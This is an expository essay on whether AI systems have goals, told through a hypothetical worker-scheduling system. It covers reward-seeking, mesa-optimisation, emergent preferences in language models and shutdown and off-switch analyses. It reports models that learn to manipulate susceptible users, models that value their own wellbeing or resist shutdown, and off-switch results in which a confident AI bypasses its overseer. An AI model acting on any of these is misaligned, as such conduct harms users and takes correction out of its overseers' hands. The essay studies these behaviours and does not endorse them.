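Whether a system pursues reward also depends on how its software is designed. Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning. A comment under the forum post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objects that programs that search ahead, such as AlphaGo, do maximise reward directly, using learned habits to guide the search. A scheduler built this way would predict the reward of each candidate schedule and pick the one with the highest. Turner accepts that some systems could pursue reward, and expects very capable ones to care about it somewhat, though not primarily.

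The case that a scheduler seeks reward is therefore weak if it has never had a chance to affect its own score, and stronger if it has found such chances and benefited from them. Giving a system write access to its own score would be the developer's mistake. But if someone removed that access and the system then got the worker to enter false figures, it would have a goal that neither the developer nor the employer shares, since the employer cares about the score only as a sign of work done.

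### A search inside the policy

A policy organised around desk time might be a set of habits that happen to keep the worker at the desk, or it might compare possible schedules and choose the one with the most desk time. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the word *optimiser* only for the second kind of system, which searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on a criterion explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching.

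Training is a search through possible settings of a network's parameters. *Mesa-optimisation* occurs when this search produces a network that does its own searching ("mesa" is the opposite of "meta"). The criterion that guides the network's search is its *mesa-objective*. No programmer writes it, and it only needs to produce good results during training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Its mesa-objective might be "reach a door" or "reach something red", and nobody would find out which until it entered a maze with blue doors and other red objects. They call matching the mesa-objective to the reward *inner alignment*, and matching the reward to the programmers' intentions *outer alignment*.

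The far-sighted learner is not a mesa-optimiser, because a programmer wrote the step that compares its stored action values. A large network trained on the same task might learn to run its own search, simulating the coming weeks and comparing schedules by desk time. That network would be harder to correct than a set of habits. If the employer banned late shifts, habits formed around them would stop working, but the network would find another way to increase desk time, such as shortening lunches.

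In 2019, the evidence that training produces mesa-optimisers, networks that themselves optimise, was indirect. Hubinger and colleagues cited systems with planning built in, and experiments in which networks learned optimisation algorithms. They also used humans as an analogy, since evolution produced brains that plan for ends other than reproduction. Langosco and colleagues say their CoinRun work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and that goals can misgeneralise without it. Their agent went through the permeable wall, but it would have stopped there if it had been searching for the positions its critic valued most. This is slight evidence against that kind of search, though the agent might have searched by some other criterion.

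Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. This matters for the question of goals because a policy without search could still pursue desk time persistently and by several routes. If researchers found a search with its own criterion inside the scheduler, even a representationalist would have good reason to attribute a goal to the scheduler. To find one, they would have to examine the network as well as its schedules.

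### When changing the worker is easier than helping

Any of these faults could occur in software that runs a factory, but software that manages a person can also raise output by changing the person. For example, better task assignments might add 1 unit a week from the start, while feedback that makes the worker feel guilty about taking breaks might lower output by 4 units in the first week, when the worker is upset, and then add 2 units every week. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, better assignments score higher over any period of up to eight weeks, and guilt scores higher over any longer period. Over an unlimited period, guilt adds a discounted total of 14 units and better assignments add 10.

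Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this kind of incentive with a separate reward function for each state of mind the person could be in. In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and rates it −100. Once it has made him a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further exposure +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if its horizon is longer than two steps. They also prove a more general result for simplified cases where the person can change only once, irreversibly. If the best average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, a system with a long enough horizon has an incentive to cause the change.

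A longer horizon can make influence either more or less attractive. It gives a system time for influence that takes many steps, or that lowers reward at first and makes up the loss later, but it can also make later harm count. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets clicks today and makes users distrust the site later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. If guilt leads to burnout in the sixth month, a scheduler trained on whole years could learn to avoid causing guilt, provided the simulation included burnout.

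The incentive is hard to remove by choosing a different objective. Carroll and colleagues compare eight, and find that each either permits influence the person may not want or is too cautious to be much use. Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences prevents him from changing his mind for good reasons, while scoring by his final preferences leaves the system free to shape them. The most cautious proposal allows only policies that every version of Bob would like at least as well as having no system, and in his case the only such policy is to do nothing. The scheduler is in one respect worse than all of these, because its reward is the worker's output rather than the worker's approval, so the worker's objections don't count before or after their preferences change.

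A developer might try to avoid the problem by setting the discount factor to 0, so that the system gives no weight to later rewards from changing the worker. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that this precaution can fail. They studied algorithms that change their own future inputs, as a news feed does when it changes what its readers like. They call an incentive to do this *hidden* if the algorithm doesn't learn to act on it.

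In one experiment, agents played a simple game in which they chose each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating reduces the current reward by half a unit and adds one unit to the next round's reward, so an agent that counts only the present should always defect. Ordinary learners with a discount factor of 0, meaning they ignore future rewards, almost always did. The researchers then trained many such learners together and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often cooperated even though each still learned only from its present reward, because the selection favoured agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

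Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 sometimes failed even without this selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its current action was usually the same as its previous one, so it attributed the benefits of cooperating in the previous round to cooperating in the current round.

A software firm could reproduce the selection effect unintentionally. It might sell twenty versions of a short-sighted scheduler, drop the worst-performing versions every quarter and copy the best. The surviving versions would include any that had happened to make their workers easier to get output from.

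Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Selection among 20 recommenders made predictions more accurate but also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made, largely solved the problem in the simple game but did not work well on the news site. They built the readers' suggestibility into the simulation, so the result does not show how suggestible real readers are.

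Williams and colleagues found that a language model could learn to influence people from conversations of only one or two exchanges. In one set-up, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later gave better ratings if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers concede that this set-up is unrealistic, but in another experiment, which used therapy-like conversations, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from background details that suggested they were gullible or dependent, and encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

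An employer would find this hard to notice. If the scheduler learned from workers' ratings of its coaching, it might praise one worker in fifty for skipping lunch and treat the other forty-nine well, and its average scores would look fine. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users did no worse than the original. Adding safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour when all users were susceptible.

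These experiments, which used only simulated users, provide little evidence about reward over a whole year. When Williams and colleagues extended the horizon to as many as ten steps, training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They suspect their training method was too weak.

The aim of getting good ratings predicts both the model's sound advice and its harmful advice, which a simple habit of encouraging people does not. If the best explanation is the simplest one that predicts well, this is a reason to attribute that goal to the model. The developer is still to blame for what the model learned, because ratings from susceptible users are a poor reward. But when the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such reasoning may not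 reflect how the model reached its answer.

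## Preferences that appear without being specified

The scheduler that learned to maximise desk time has a preference that neither the employer nor the developer specified. An *emergent preference* is a stable pattern of choice that appears through training without anyone specifying it. The developer could trace the preference for desk time to a coincidence in the simulation. Emergent preferences are much harder to trace in language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and then from many ratings. Most research on emergent preferences concerns these models. A language-model agent that assigns a worker's tasks might favour some tasks for reasons unrelated to output.

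### When choices are consistent

Suppose such an agent repeatedly decides which of two tasks the worker should do next. Its choices are *complete* if, for any two tasks, it either prefers one or is indifferent. If its choices are *transitive*, and it prefers customer calls to invoices and invoices to a report, then it also prefers calls to the report. Its choices are *stable under rewording* if they stay the same when someone rewords the task descriptions.

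Now suppose the agent picks calls over invoices, invoices over the report, and the report over calls. No utility function fits this cycle, because it would have to give calls a higher number than invoices, invoices a higher number than the report, and the report a higher number than calls. The cycle could also waste the worker's time. If the report is on today's schedule and a manager suggests invoices, the agent makes the change. It then swaps invoices for calls, and calls for the report, which returns the worker to the original schedule after three changes.

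An agent that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. An agent that always picked the task whose name came first alphabetically would never produce one, but it would switch from calls to invoices if someone renamed invoices "billing". This is why it matters whether choices stay the same when the tasks are reworded.

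The far-sighted learner chooses by comparing stored numbers, so its choices in any one state are automatically complete and transitive. Consistency is more informative in a language model, because nobody built it to rank outcomes.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for this kind of consistency. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed the models two outcomes at a time, asked which they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options, so each pair yielded a probability instead of a single answer.

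To turn these probabilities into a utility function, they used a *Thurstonian model*. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the averages and variances that best reproduce all the observed choices. It can't reproduce the cycle of calls, invoices and report, because an outcome with a higher average always wins more than half the time. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that the researchers held back, the model's choices are fairly consistent.

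Larger and more capable models had more consistent preferences. Among the largest, the probability that three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted held-back choices more accurately, and different models' utilities became more alike. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. Their evidence is weaker for completeness than for transitivity, because they measured how decisive the models were, and an agent that is firmly indifferent between two outcomes also has complete preferences.

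Some of the preferences concerned AI systems themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. Several models tended to favour outcomes in which AI systems similar to them spread, with a correlation above 50% in some cases. Larger models were also less willing to accept a future in which their preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models tended to rank outcomes lower if they gave an AI coercive power.

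The most quotable figures are exchange rates, such as the estimate that GPT-4o values one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. The researchers calculated these rates by fitting a curve, U = a ln(N) + b, to the utility of N units of each good. If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them depends on the gap in utility divided by a, so a small gap can produce a large exchange rate when a is small. On a scale where most utilities lie between about −3 and 3, a rate of ten to one needs a gap of 2.3 if a is 1, but only 0.46 if a is 0.2.

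### How much depends on the question

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) directly challenges these exchange rates. GPT-4o consistently valued human lives equally, whatever their nationality, when the researchers let it give a neutral answer, but it again favoured some countries over others when they removed that option.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They found that when GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the utility functions then fitted the models' other choices much better. They inferred that the models were using a fixed letter to express indifference. If so, a forced choice can show indifference, and the format alone doesn't explain why GPT-4o ranked the countries. A slight leaning that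 decides the answer only when the model has to pick one would explain both results, but that is much weaker than being willing to sacrifice ten people for one.

Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, rephrased the questions and placed them after long software logs. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it ranked the outcomes much as before. This suggests that the rankings are stable under rewording, but in every version the models had to choose between two outcomes.

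In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, free time and loss of memory, in five formats. One was the forced choice from *Utility Engineering*. Two offered points with a rising penalty and recorded when the model stopped collecting them. The fourth asked for an exchange rate, and the fifth asked the model to predict its own choice. Of the variation between models' rankings, 87.6% depended on the format and only 12.4% held across formats. In simulated data with no format effect, the format-dependent share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of cases. Hung estimates that measuring a model's ranking reliably would take about 38 formats.

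These percentages come from a short research sprint and cover only five models, because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers. They also leave out preferences that all the models share, since those don't distinguish one model from another. The result is a good reason to distrust claims that one model values its survival more than another does, but a weaker reason to doubt that models in general avoid certain outcomes. Even so, the format may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. Hung notes that *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), which used trade-offs involving outcomes such as shutdown, reported coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the combinations it tested and none in 54.2%.

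### Preferences with consequences

A model's *stated preference* is what it says it would choose, and its *revealed preference* is what it chooses when it has to face the consequences. The two often differ in people. Placing a question in a story isn't enough to reveal a preference. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' general principles with their choices in more detailed scenarios, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that those choices were still hypothetical.

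In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what three Claude models said they liked with what they chose. They first asked the models what they would most like to talk about, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness. Each model then explored four virtual rooms of letters. One room contained its favourite topics, and the others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. With no costs or rewards, Opus 4 took 42% of its letters from the favourite room and Sonnet 4 took 55%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 took 26%, about the share expected by chance.

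In another version, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the room of criticism cost 2. The favourite room's share fell to 36% for Opus 4 and 28% for Sonnet 4. When the rooms paid coins instead, 2 for the favourite and 20 for the room of criticism, the favourite room's share was 33% for Opus 4 and 25% for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 3.7 mostly pursued the coins, going in and out of the best-paying room to collect an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.

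The experiment shows that what Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 said about their interests helped to predict what they read, but it doesn't show that they would give up much to read it. Tagliabue and Dung argue that even a share of about 25% suggests a strong preference when the favourite room costs ten times as much. But the models started with 200 coins, enough to enter that room ten times, and the coins had no stated use. A single fee also let them read as many letters there as they liked.

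The same study found that models' reports about themselves changed easily with the prompt. On a wellbeing questionnaire with scores from 42 to 294, Sonnet 4 averaged 170, but its average rose to 198 when the researchers told it to assume it disliked cats. Its answers were still consistent with one another within each version of the prompt, so consistency under one prompt doesn't establish a stable preference.

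Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. When the models could choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, they picked the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words into alphabetical order, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models, whose choices also contained fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. All 20 models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. An agent with that preference might put off telling a worker that their work had got worse.

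Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent because training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, which doesn't easily explain why models would dislike them. Wang and colleagues also found that nearly every model liked "leisure" questions best. But they built those questions from what models wrote when free to write anything, so a model may pick them simply because it is already likely to produce the answers.

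A model may show preferences when it chooses between tasks but not try harder to bring about an outcome it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the text won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. These rankings were very consistent, predicting on average 94.4% of the choices that weren't used to fit them. Yet judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead stressed how important it was to do well, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time, so the models could evidently write better than they did for an outcome they preferred.

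This is strong evidence against assuming that a ranking motivates a model. However, the outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies, so the experiment didn't test whether models work harder for a benefit to themselves. Preferences may also affect persistence without affecting the quality of writing. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money.

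### Measurements in system cards

Developers have begun to measure preferences too. Anthropic's 2026 *system card* for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model, has a section on the model's preferences. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of that section, Anthropic had its models choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 invented ones. The best predictors of the choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested. It was also the first model whose choices had a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, meaning that it favoured complex tasks with room to explore on its own.

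Such comparisons are more informative if one option is to do nothing. *do llms have stable preferences* explains that Anthropic set the rating of this option to zero in its earlier card for the Claude 4 models. A negative rating therefore means that the model would usually decline the task if it could.

Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so their preference for helpful, harmless tasks is largely one it specified. Their preference for difficulty and independence is more likely to be emergent, though training on long, hard tasks could also have produced it. This preference would matter to an employer if it led an agent to analyse a worker's habits in elaborate detail when a simple rota would do.

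It is hard to know how far to trust the measurements. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as though it had learned in training how to answer them (Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*). *Section 5*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, says the model's expressed preferences were harder to influence with leading questions than those of earlier models, and that they correlated with internal representations of emotion. This suggests the answers are not just memorised, but training could have shaped the internal representations too.

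### Text, character or goal

Suppose a language-model agent consistently prefers training days to extra shifts for a worker. It may be repeating advice from the many management books in its training text. Or its developer may have trained it to behave as a supportive assistant, which would favour training days. Or it may be trying to make the worker more skilled because that is one of its goals.

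If the preference comes from human text, it should be present after *pretraining*, when a model learns to predict text, and models trained on similar text should share it. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that large models' preferences converge because their training text overlaps. Such leanings can persist through later training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that they affect even reward models, which developers use to score replies.

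If a preference belongs to a character trained into the model, it should appear or change after pretraining, and change again when the model plays a different character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes such changes and warns that the preferences a model displays may belong to the persona it adopts.

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on where a preference forms. It found that models name Nike when asked for a running-shoe brand but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In three models with published training stages, pretraining had already linked the recommended brand with advice. A later stage, which trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, shifted the recommendations by 11 to 24 percentage points, although those answers mentioned almost no brands. It also moved the models' choice of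 sauce from ketchup to pesto. Parikh suspects that the AI models that judged the answers passed on their taste, but hasn't established this. The shift shows that this later stage can change which brand a model prefers even when its own data doesn't mention that brand, so Wang and colleagues' failure to find an obvious source for some preferences is weak evidence that training didn't supply them.

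*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) points out that one model's choices alone can't show whether its views on teaching came from pretraining, human feedback or the model's size. To tell, researchers need to compare the same model at different stages of training, or models with the same pretraining but different later training.

Evidence that a preference is a goal has to come from what the model does when nobody is asking what it prefers. If the employer cancelled the training budget, an agent with the worker's skill as a goal would look for another way to build it, even if output fell. An agent that merely repeats good advice would be more likely to recommend training when asked and otherwise fill the week with shifts. Zhou and Ackerman's results are evidence against treating the preferences they tested as goals, while the donation results in *Value Leakage* support treating the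 preferences it covers as goals. Shutdown experiments test whether a preference for its own continuation affects a model's behaviour in the same way.

A preference could fit all three descriptions. Text and character explain where it came from, while "goal" describes what it does. A person can pick up a love of gardening from books, make it part of how they see themselves, and spend every weekend digging. Similarly, even if an agent's preference for training began in management books, it could still affect the schedule.

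### Why an emergent preference need not be selfish

The term "emergent" describes how a preference arose, and an emergent preference need not benefit the model that has it. For example, a model gains nothing when someone buys pesto, and Wang and colleagues' models preferred questions that they could answer helpfully. A developer could also deliberately give a scheduler a self-regarding goal by rewarding it for every month it stayed in operation.

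An employer who suspected that an agent favoured itself could test it with a design from *Social Priors* (2026), which presents the same task in several versions that differ only in who benefits: a user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. If the agent chose the task more often when it would benefit itself, that would be some evidence of self-interest. If it chose the task equally often in every version, its preference would be for the task itself.

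An emergent preference can also match the operator's objective one week and conflict with it the next. In the training-day example, an agent that always prefers training maximises output when the worker has three more weeks to use the new skill, but the same preference reduces the employer's output somewhat if the worker is leaving after next week. The agent gains nothing in either case, and the worker takes the skill to their next job.

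## What it means to serve an operator, and to serve oneself

It is hard to say whom a system serves when the choice that raises output also makes the system difficult to remove.

Suppose the scheduling and coaching system can coach the worker in two ways. It can teach them to plan their own days, after which they produce 9 units a week with or without the system. Or it can tell them what to do hour by hour. They then produce 10 units a week while the system runs, but they get out of practice at planning, so their output would fall to 5 if the employer removed the system. The system costs the employer the equivalent of 2 units a week.

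If the worker has learned to plan, the employer can cancel the contract and still get 9 units a week without paying the fee. If the worker has become dependent on the software, the employer will renew, because 10 − 2 = 8 is better than 5. The developer then keeps its fee, and the software stays in use. Compared with teaching, hour-by-hour coaching therefore raises measured output by one unit a week but leaves the employer one unit worse off after the fee.

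### Service as dependence

Knowing who benefits from the coaching doesn't settle whom it serves. Rain benefits a farmer, but it would fall just the same if the farmer wanted a dry week. A system *serves* a party to the extent that its behaviour would change with that party's objective or interests, in a way that promotes them. (The last condition excludes a saboteur, who also pays close attention to what the employer wants.)

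Suppose the employer decides that its workers should be able to manage without software. If the system then teaches the worker to plan, this is evidence that it was serving the employer even while it made the worker dependent. If it carries on as before, the dependence has some other explanation. A system can also serve an employer in only some matters, or serve several parties at once.

The far-sighted learner can serve the employer indirectly even if its policy is frozen, provided the developer trained it for what this employer wanted and would have trained it differently for another employer. If the developer sells the same policy to everyone, the policy depends on what customers in general want, and it reflects this employer's objective only because the employer chose to buy it.

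### Instructions, wishes and interests

An employer's *instructions* are what it tells the system to do. Its *wishes* are what it wants to happen, including conditions it never thought to mention. Its *interests* are what would in fact be good for it.

Suppose the employer tells the system to get as much output as possible in the next twelve weeks. Constant overtime would yield 11 units a week, or 132 in total, but the worker would burn out and spend the following eight weeks on sick leave. An ordinary schedule would yield 9 units a week, or 108 by the deadline and 180 over the full twenty weeks. Overtime best meets the instruction. But if the employer hadn't thought about sick leave, it would probably prefer the ordinary schedule, and a system that served the employer's wishes would at least mention the problem.

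Now suppose the employer knows about the burnout and wants the overtime anyway, because it believes it can find a replacement in a week, when hiring actually takes two months. The employer's instructions and wishes now agree, but they conflict with its interests. A system that served those interests would try to correct the mistake, and might refuse to schedule the overtime if the employer wouldn't listen. Allowing such refusals is a problem because an employer can't easily tell a system that disobeys for the good of the firm from one that disobeys for some goal of its own.

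So far the worker's health has mattered only because sick leave hurts the employer. If a replacement who produced 9 units a week really could start after one week, overtime would yield 132 + 63 = 195 units over the twenty weeks. The employer's instructions, wishes and financial interests might then all favour burning the worker out. A system that still refused would be serving the worker, or following a rule its developer had trained into it.

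### What looks like serving itself

A system serves itself to the extent that its own continuation, resources or state would affect its behaviour even if they made no difference to anything else it pursued. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich similarly call an AI "selfish" to the extent that its unconditional goals include its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, regardless of what its designers want.

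Boudry and Friederich apply the word literally only to systems with *situational awareness*, which understand what they are, how they were trained and how they affect the world. A chess program lacks this understanding, and so does the far-sighted learner, whose 1,300 situations describe the worker and the calendar but not the software. The learner could still learn to make the worker dependent, because dependent workers log more. A language-model agent that can read its own contract might encourage dependence to secure a renewal, but the same coaching has at least six other explanations.

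| Explanation | Why the system makes the worker dependent | What would lead it to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regarding goal | It stays in use | A guarantee that it will stay in use anyway |
| Staying in use as a means | It expects output to be lower under its replacement | A replacement that would raise output further |
| Pursuing a proxy | Logged output is higher | Evidence that teaching would raise logged output more |
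| Serving the developer | The developer keeps its fee | The developer's wish to move customers to a new product |
| Siding with the worker | The worker likes having the help | The worker's wish to manage alone |
| Misreading an instruction | It takes "support the worker" to mean constant help | A clearer instruction |
| Playing a role | The prompt makes it sound like an indispensable mentor | A prompt with the same instructions in a different tone |

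A model that misreads its instructions can look like it is protecting itself. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses an experiment in which some language models kept working after a warning that their next step would shut them down. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the apparent resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown would erase the models to make way for a more capable system. A model protecting itself would have had more reason to resist after hearing that.

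In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry explains much apparent deception and blackmail by language models as role-playing. The models learned from human writing, so they produce deceit where it suits the story, just as they declare undying love in a romance novel. This is a reason not to infer a selfish motive from one dramatic conversation. It is less reassuring about the effects, since a worker who spends a year with an agent playing the indispensable mentor will be no better at planning than if the agent had a selfish motive. And if the agent kept up the role under every prompt, little would distinguish the role from a goal.

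### Staying in use as a means

A system that places no value on its own survival may still have a reason to keep running. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that certain means, including self-preservation, are useful for a wide range of final goals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the idea to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that nobody needs to program a drive for self-preservation, because being disabled would stop a system from making progress towards almost any objective. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of fetching coffee, which a machine can't do once it has been shut down.

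Thorstad separates the argument that AI agents will avoid shutdown into steps. Staying in operation would raise an agent's chance of achieving many different goals, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation, and therefore to avoid shutdown. His main objection is to the first inference. An agent may have several goals, and one of them might be respect for what people want. A scheduler that valued both output and the employer's right to choose its own software could accept being removed even if it expected output to fall. To predict what it would do, we need to know its other goals and how much weight it gives each one.

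Some goals are even better served by removing the AI. If the scheduler's goal were for the worker to manage without help, the scheduler would become unnecessary once it succeeded. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) cites a related criticism, that agents with different goals may also pursue different intermediate strategies.

Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version of the argument, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises as "motivationally inert". Their result describes what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values, so it is weak evidence about an agent with one particular set of values. A developer who trains a scheduler on output doesn't choose its goal at random.

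Thorstad sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that clarifies the role of the goal. In it, an agent can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several ways and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Under these assumptions, the agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a shutdown, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

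Suppose the scheduler's only goal is output, and it expects to get 10 units a week from the worker. On Thornley's assumptions, it would block a replacement if it expected that system to get only 7 units, but would arrange its own removal if it expected the replacement to get 12. A system whose final goal was to stay in operation would block both. We can therefore infer little about whom a system serves from its resistance to removal unless we know what it expects to happen afterwards.

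### The off-switch game

A system might resist shutdown even if its only goal were the operator's good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise value for a human but is uncertain what the human values. The robot can take an action without giving the human a chance to stop it, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

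Suppose the action is to start a new coaching programme for the worker. The scheduler assigns a 0.6 probability that the programme will build skill and be worth +10 to the employer, and a 0.4 probability that it will create dependence and be worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A well-informed employer would allow the programme only if it was good, so deferring to the employer has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The scheduler therefore gains 4 units by leaving the employer able to stop the programme.

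Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The benefit comes from the information in the human's decision. If the employer instead allowed programmes at random 60% of the time, deferring would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, compared with 2 for acting at once, so the scheduler should not defer. A robot that reasons this way will try to prevent lightning from shutting it down, but will let a person who knows what they want switch it off.

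The result changes if the robot is certain and the human makes mistakes. Suppose the scheduler is sure that the programme is worth 10, and the employer stops good programmes one time in ten. Deferring is then worth 9 on average and acting is worth 10, so the scheduler bypasses the employer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a driverless car that shouldn't give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

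Assume that gains and losses are equal, that the employer is equally likely to make either kind of mistake, and that the scheduler estimates the programme is more likely good than bad. Deferring is then better whenever the employer is less likely to be wrong than the scheduler. A scheduler that is 60% confident should therefore defer to an employer who errs up to 40% of the time, but one that is 95% confident should bypass an employer who errs 10% of the time.

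In every version of the off-switch game, the robot places no value on its own survival. A scheduler that disables its off switch may therefore be trying to serve its operator but be too sure that it knows what the operator wants. A selfish scheduler might wait for permission because operators renew obedient software. Making the system less certain of what the operator wants is one remedy for overconfidence, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes it ineffective, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

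The remedy also depends on a well-informed operator. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) consider cases where the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

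| | Old-version code | New-version code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair do better if the AI runs old-version code without asking, since that code can at worst fail harmlessly, and waits only when it has new-version code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even an AI that completely shares the goals of a perfectly rational user should sometimes act without permission.

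Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can sometimes make the best policy less deferential. But if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, the human can safely have the final say. An employer who wants the final say over the coaching programme would need both the output figures and the system's evidence about how well the worker plans alone.

Dependence also makes the employer's decisions harder to interpret. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), one principle of designs like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. But an employer with a dependent worker renews the contract because 8 units is better than 5. If the system treated the renewal as approval of its coaching, it would be learning from a choice that the coaching had forced.

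### Whether selection makes systems selfish

Natural selection is one proposed reason an AI system might come to value its own continuation for its own sake. The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2024) argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, and that future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies.

Boudry and Friederich accept that commercial AI may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. Systems differ, some do better than others, and successful ones pass on their features. But they argue that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Many dogs are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive ones or stopped them from reproducing. Humans still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and discard, so they regard these systems as domesticated. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since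 people also breed fighting dogs and could build AI weapons. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect selfishness unless AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human control.

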